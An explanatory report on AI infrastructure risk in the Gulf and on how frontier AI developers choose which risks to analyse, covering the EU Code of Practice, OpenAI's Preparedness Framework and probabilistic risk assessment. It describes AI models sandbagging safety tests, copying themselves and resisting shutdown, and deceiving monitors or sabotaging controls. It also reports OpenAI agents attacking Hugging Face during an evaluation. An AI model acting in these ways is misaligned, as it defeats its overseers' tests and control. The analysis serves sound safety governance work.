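EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally gone ahead despite much higher insurance costs. The threat has also continued. Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as potential targets in March, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened those who help AI firms that aid military action. The danger to a data centre can therefore depend on its other customers, and the hospital may have no way of knowing who they are.

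The UAE is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt campus across the country, and officials have hinted at underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Spreading the buildings out would limit the damage from a single strike but would do less against a long campaign, because every site would still be within range. A distant backup makes more sense for the hospital. AWS keeps its zones close together partly so that data can pass between them with very little delay, but the hospital can easily tolerate a scan taking a few extra seconds to reach another continent.

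The law may be the harder problem if patients' records have to stay in the country. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive describes a possible solution called a "digital embassy", in which a customer's systems can move abroad while its own country keeps control of them. He adds that banks and some other customers would need their regulators' approval. The hospital should settle the legal question before a war, because it might have only a day to act after one begins.

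### When an outage endangers people

Every outage is a commercial loss for the data centre's owner. Esparza and colleagues cite an average cost of $8,851 a minute for unplanned downtime. At that rate, a four-hour outage would cost about $2.1 million, whether the servers were recommending films or analysing brain scans.

An outage causes only a commercial loss if the people who rely on the service can wait or can get the same result in time by other means. Suppose the hospital receives three urgent scans an hour on an ordinary night, and its radiologists can read six an hour without the model. A four-hour outage then costs the hospital some overtime and harms nobody. But a war could both cause the outage and injure enough people in the city to raise the number of urgent scans to 12 an hour. The queue would then grow by six scans an hour and reach 24 after four hours.

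Services that seem purely commercial can also have vulnerable users. IBTimes UK points out that thousands of workers in the UAE depend on their phones to get their wages and send money home. When the bank's app failed, the bank directed people with urgent transactions to its branches. Workers without savings who needed the money for food or medicine might not have been able to wait for the app to work again.

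The hospital's dependence on the model can grow without anyone deciding that it should. In the model's first year, the radiologists could easily go back to reading unmarked scans. After ten years, some of them might never have worked without the marks, and the hospital might have hired fewer people because the model saved time. An outage that would have been harmless in the first year could then cause dangerous delays. At least once a year, the hospital should measure how quickly its radiologists read scans without the model, and reopen the data-centre screening if they have become slower.

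The risk scale in ISO/IEC 22237 doesn't separate these cases, because it gives "loss of critical service" and "loss of life" the same top rating. An operator could add a column for harm to people, but would need to know what its customers use the servers for. The hospital has to tell the operator this, including how long it can manage without the model, and get the operator's response written into the contract.

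### What operators disclose

It is unclear whether any operator has published a screening of a named data centre that gives the criterion and assumption for each hazard. The three studies of exposure all rely on outside data. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centres it has, according to Chan. The National reports that Oracle is reluctant to reveal where all of its new data centres in the Gulf are, because "we don't want any bad actors to somehow figure it out".

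Operators have a good reason for secrecy, as the hospital does for keeping its list of dropped hazards private. But the buildings are so large that hiding their location is unlikely to work. Secrecy also doesn't protect against floods or heat, and it prevents customers from checking whether the operator has considered those hazards.

An operator could publish the hazards it considered and its criteria for dropping some of them without giving the address or the details of its defences. It could show the rest to customers such as hospitals under a confidentiality agreement. A hospital should at least ask which hazards the operator dropped, when the generator last ran for a full day, and which single event could disable both the main site and its backup. If the operator won't answer the last question, the hospital should arrange a backup with another company, at a location the hospital chooses.

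## How developers of general-purpose AI choose which risks to analyse

The hospital's scan-reading model has one job, so its analysts can ask whether each hazard could make a diagnosis wrong or late. A *general-purpose AI model* can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The same model might help a radiologist draft a report and help a criminal write ransomware. Its developer has to consider hazards that come from the model's own abilities and behaviour, and no single loss of concern covers them all.

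### Why the usual inputs are missing

A robotaxi company can list the streets and weather in which its cars may drive, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all of the model's uses, because customers keep finding new ones after release.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, contrast general-purpose AI models with a power network. Engineers can diagram the network's generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts in this way. The model may also fail in ways nobody anticipated, and its developer changes it with each release. They write that, for a traditional risk analyst, this is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

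The record of AI accidents is also short. Older industries learned about safety gradually from their accidents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn from the first such harm.

Tests fill only part of this gap. A model that fails to produce a working cyberattack may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions and tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use, but analysts need an upper bound to screen a hazard out.

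### The EU Code's four fixed risks

The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

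Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
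- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A fixed list has the same advantage here as in the German nuclear rules, because no developer can dismiss a listed risk before studying it.

### How signatories look for other risks

Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four the Code specifies. They start with five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. From these they compile a list, using sources such as incident records, information about similar models and anything relevant the EU's AI Office has told them. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power.

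Developers then analyse where each risk could come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities as possible sources, such as long-term planning, and 10 propensities, such as a tendency to "hallucinate" false information. It also lists 13 other sources, including the model's access to tools and its number of users.

Signatories also examine the nature of each risk, using nine characteristics:

| Characteristic | The Code's wording | Role |
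|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | "The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities" | Essential |
| Market impact | "The risk has significant impact on the Union market" | Essential |
| Spread | "Said impact can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | Essential |
| Capability-dependent | "The risk increases with model capabilities", or may first appear in the most capable models | Contributing |
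| Reach-dependent | "The risk increases with model reach" | Contributing |
| High velocity | "The risk can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations" | Contributing |
| Compounding or cascading | "The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions" | Contributing |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | "the risk creates persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" (or permanent ones) | Contributing |
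| Asymmetric impact | "A small number of actors or events" can set off disproportionate harm | Contributing |

The Code lists nine "considerations", but three are in effect conditions, because they come from the Act's legal definition of systemic risk and a risk that lacks any one of them falls outside it. The other six only add weight. The Code sets no minimum number of these six and no scoring method, so two developers could reach different decisions about the same risk.

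The first condition can exclude serious harms. The chairs who led the drafting explain that a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Signatories must draw on a set of examples when they compile their list, including fake sexual images of real people. A developer could still drop these images at the next step by arguing that much weaker models produce them equally well.

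For each risk that remains, signatories write scenarios of how it could occur and estimate its probability and severity, in words or numbers. They also define measurable *tiers* of model capability to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk outside the fixed four, signatories may use other criteria, so a developer can't leave a risk off the list just because it lacks a good measurement.

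### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, published its own selection rule in April 2025. It gives a capability the closest attention, as a *Tracked Category*, only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| Plausible | "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or find tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
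| Severe | The area contains "a plausible threat model" that leads to severe harm |
| Net new | "The outcome cannot currently be realized as described" with tools and resources such as those of 2021, without frontier AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | "its severe harms are immediately felt, or are inevitable" because no feasible remedy exists |

OpenAI defines *severe harm* as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through other policies.

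The three areas that passed screening are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

A risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to be tracked, so a single misjudgement is enough to exclude it. Suppose a risk does meet all five, and OpenAI's staff have a 90% chance of judging each criterion correctly. If their errors are independent, the risk has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of passing.

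### Hazards that nobody can measure

OpenAI has a practical reason for requiring that risks be measurable, since a threshold that nobody can test would never trigger safeguards. But the requirement tends to exclude the hazards that people understand least. One is *sandbagging*, a model's tendency to perform differently in safety tests than in real use. Sandbagging can hide a dangerous ability, and it undermines the tests that OpenAI would need to track it.

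OpenAI's remedy is a second list, the *Research Categories*, which have no capability thresholds. Some need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks.

| Research Category | The concern | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | A model carries out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
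| Sandbagging | Test results don't reflect real abilities | Test in a way that overcomes it, or assume a pessimistic upper bound |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | A model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | A model deceives its monitors or sabotages its controls | Require safeguards that still work if it does |
| Nuclear and radiological | A model helps someone obtain or build such a weapon | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

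The upper bound for sandbagging is a form of bounding analysis, and a better answer to poor measurement than dropping the hazard.

OpenAI gives two reasons for moving nuclear weapons to this list. The first is that building one requires fissile material and special equipment, which are hard to get. The second is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The first reason is evidence that the risk is low, but the second means only that OpenAI can't measure the risk by itself.

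In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, which showed how serious a hazard on the second list can be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that the company should not rely only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) to contain highly capable models. The 2025 framework had used a cyberattack without human direction as its example of long-range autonomy, and had warned that a model with both this autonomy and strong cyber skills might bypass sandboxing. OpenAI had therefore identified the hazard but set no threshold for it. A threshold might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given staff a defined point at which to act.

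### Familiar, slow and scattered harms

The "net new" criterion could exclude a familiar harm that AI makes more common. OpenAI's wording partly prevents this, because an outcome also counts as new if its scale, its cost or the type of attacker would have been impossible before. For example, criminals have long sent emails tailored to each victim, but in 2021 one person could not have written a million of them a day.

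OpenAI's criterion does not explicitly include frequency. A large ransomware attack was possible in 2021, so an analyst could argue that ten such attacks a year would not count as new. OpenAI seems to read the criterion more broadly, since one of its biological thresholds is meant to address more frequent attacks with known agents. Adding frequency to the criterion would be safer.

The fixed reference year of 2021 is a strength because it reveals gradual increases in risk. If AI raised a country's fraud losses by 20% a year, each year would look much like the one before, but after ten years losses would be about six times higher. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor.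 Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry when several developers measure risk relative to one another.

Slow harms are more likely to fail OpenAI's last criterion, which requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. For example, the hospital's radiologists might, over ten years, lose the ability to read unmarked scans. This harm fails the criterion because it is gradual and can be remedied. Nuclear analysts also drop slow hazards, but only after showing that staff would notice in time and could respond. OpenAI's criterion doesn't explicitly require evidence that anyone is monitoring for the harm. Under the EU Code, speed and irreversibility count towards including a risk but aren't required, so a slow harm can stay on the list.

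Developers also have to decide what counts as one harm. If a thousand hospitals used the same model and its errors killed three patients a year in each, the total would be 3,000 deaths a year. An analyst who added up the deaths across all the hospitals would find a severe harm by OpenAI's standard, but one who assessed each hospital separately would not.

### How persuasion left one list and entered another

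OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it without making it a Research Category. OpenAI said the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company bans using its products to manipulate political views, and investigates misuse.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but argues that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He points out that the framework's first version had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. A model with that ability could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI's severity criterion requires, so that criterion alone doesn't justify excluding persuasion. Measurability or speed might have been a stronger reason.

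In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law. The document has risk tiers for all four of the Code's fixed risks, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's own criteria had excluded and the Code brought back. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of OpenAI's approach, so the company now has two different lists of risks.

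### Changes to the rules in 2026

The other two leading developers also select risks mainly by capability, and all three changed or added to their rules in 2026.

| Developer | Basis for selection | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five criteria, plus Research Categories | A governance document in May, and a rewrite of the main framework under way by August |
| Anthropic | Capability levels, such as the ability to help create dangerous weapons, in its original policy of 2023 | A new policy from 24 February, with separate recommendations for the whole industry |
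| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, for the threats that need the strictest controls | Tracked Capability Levels added in certain domains on 17 April |

Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include systematic risk identification and an explicit decision on whether each risk is acceptable. Its new Tracked Capability Levels still depend on capability, so they differ from OpenAI's Research Categories, which cover areas without thresholds.

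Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after the attack. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the existing framework to class Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

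The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's process with developers' frameworks, but these changes have made the comparison out of date. It uses Anthropic's May 2025 policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

### Repeating the choice for each version

A developer's reasons for dropping a risk may not hold for the next model. The EU Code requires signatories to complete the whole process before a model goes on the market, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this also applies before a significant update. Signatories must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for accepting the risks would fail.

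The Code also allows a shortcut that resembles the severity criterion for nuclear hazards. For a given risk, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if:

- it foresees no materially different scenario for the risk;
- the new model scores no higher on tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
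- it knows of no other difference or reason that would materially increase the risk.

The developer can then skip the usual evaluation by outside experts. This saves effort on small updates, but a new model could match the reference model's scores and still have a new weakness that no test covers. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full process. This rule is useful for reopening an exclusion, but customers could use the model for months without a valid comparison.

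OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it goes to customers. During the research stage, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, which makes some hazards less likely if the isolation works. It tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

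Wisakanto and colleagues propose adapting probabilistic methods from nuclear power and aerospace to keep hazards in the analysis even when nobody can measure them precisely.

Developers start with a taxonomy of the system's *aspects*, including what it can do (capabilities), what it knows (domain knowledge) and what its surroundings allow it to do (affordances). Assessors work through the taxonomy and look for hazards connected with each aspect, so that they consider more than the widely discussed risks. For a general-purpose model, they might consider the ability to write software together with knowledge of hospital networks and access to the internet.

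They then trace the causal pathway from these aspects to harm in society. They can ask what harm an ability could lead to, and also what abilities a given harm would require.

Finally, assessors break each scenario into steps and use reference examples to help estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. They record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card with an overall risk estimate.

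The bands for a ransomware scenario might look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Criminals use the model to plan an attack on a hospital | 1 to 10 times a year |
| The model's help makes the attack succeed | 1% to 10% |
| The attack seriously harms a patient | 10% to 100% |

Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.001 cases a year, and multiplying the highest gives 1. The true value is unlikely to be at either end. If each step is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, and the steps are independent, the middle 90% of results runs from about 0.005 to 0.2. But the errors may well be related, because assessors who underestimate the model's skill will probably underestimate more than one step.

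Estimates this rough can show that one risk is probably a thousand times larger than another, but they can't distinguish between two similar risks. They also show where better evidence would help most. For example, an experiment on how much the model helps an attacker would narrow the second band.

The report card doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, so developers have to set that limit themselves. Assessors also can't use the method to estimate a hazard they never thought of, although a broad taxonomy makes them less likely to miss one.

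### Scores for twelve developers

Stelling and colleagues of the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. On risk identification, the median score was 16%, and a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 47%. Across all four parts of the assessment, the median was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%.

Companies scored lowest within risk identification on finding unknown risks. Most scored near zero because their frameworks focused on predefined categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and described no process for detecting new threats. Mylius had found a similar gap before he applied STPA to frontier AI.

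The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Scoring also involves judgement, and the standard comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also helped write the evaluation. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The field's youth is a weaker explanation for the 47% figure, because that figure is based on commitments that at least one company has already made. The evaluation predates the changes of 2026, so current scores could differ.

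### What remains unresolved

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, February 2026), a review by 29 authors led by the University of Oxford, covers every stage of risk management for the most capable models. It sorts the unresolved problems into three kinds: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of practices that experts already agree on.

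Researchers find that most standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose models and assume a narrower system. An early problem is defining a model's intended and unintended uses, because the rest of the analysis depends on them. They also report that developers have made comparatively little use of established hazard-analysis methods. They deliberately propose no solutions, and warn that a stage of risk management with few listed problems may just be less well understood.

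The warning about neglected methods agrees with the other two papers, but the three papers are not fully independent. Wisakanto also co-wrote the Oxford-led review, as did Murray and another member of the SaferAI team.

Their classification helps explain the scores. There is no accepted way to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a model, so that problem needs more scientific research. The near-zero scores for finding unknown risks seem to be due more to poor implementation. The EU Code already requires open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and developers could commit to such tests in their own frameworks without waiting for a new method.
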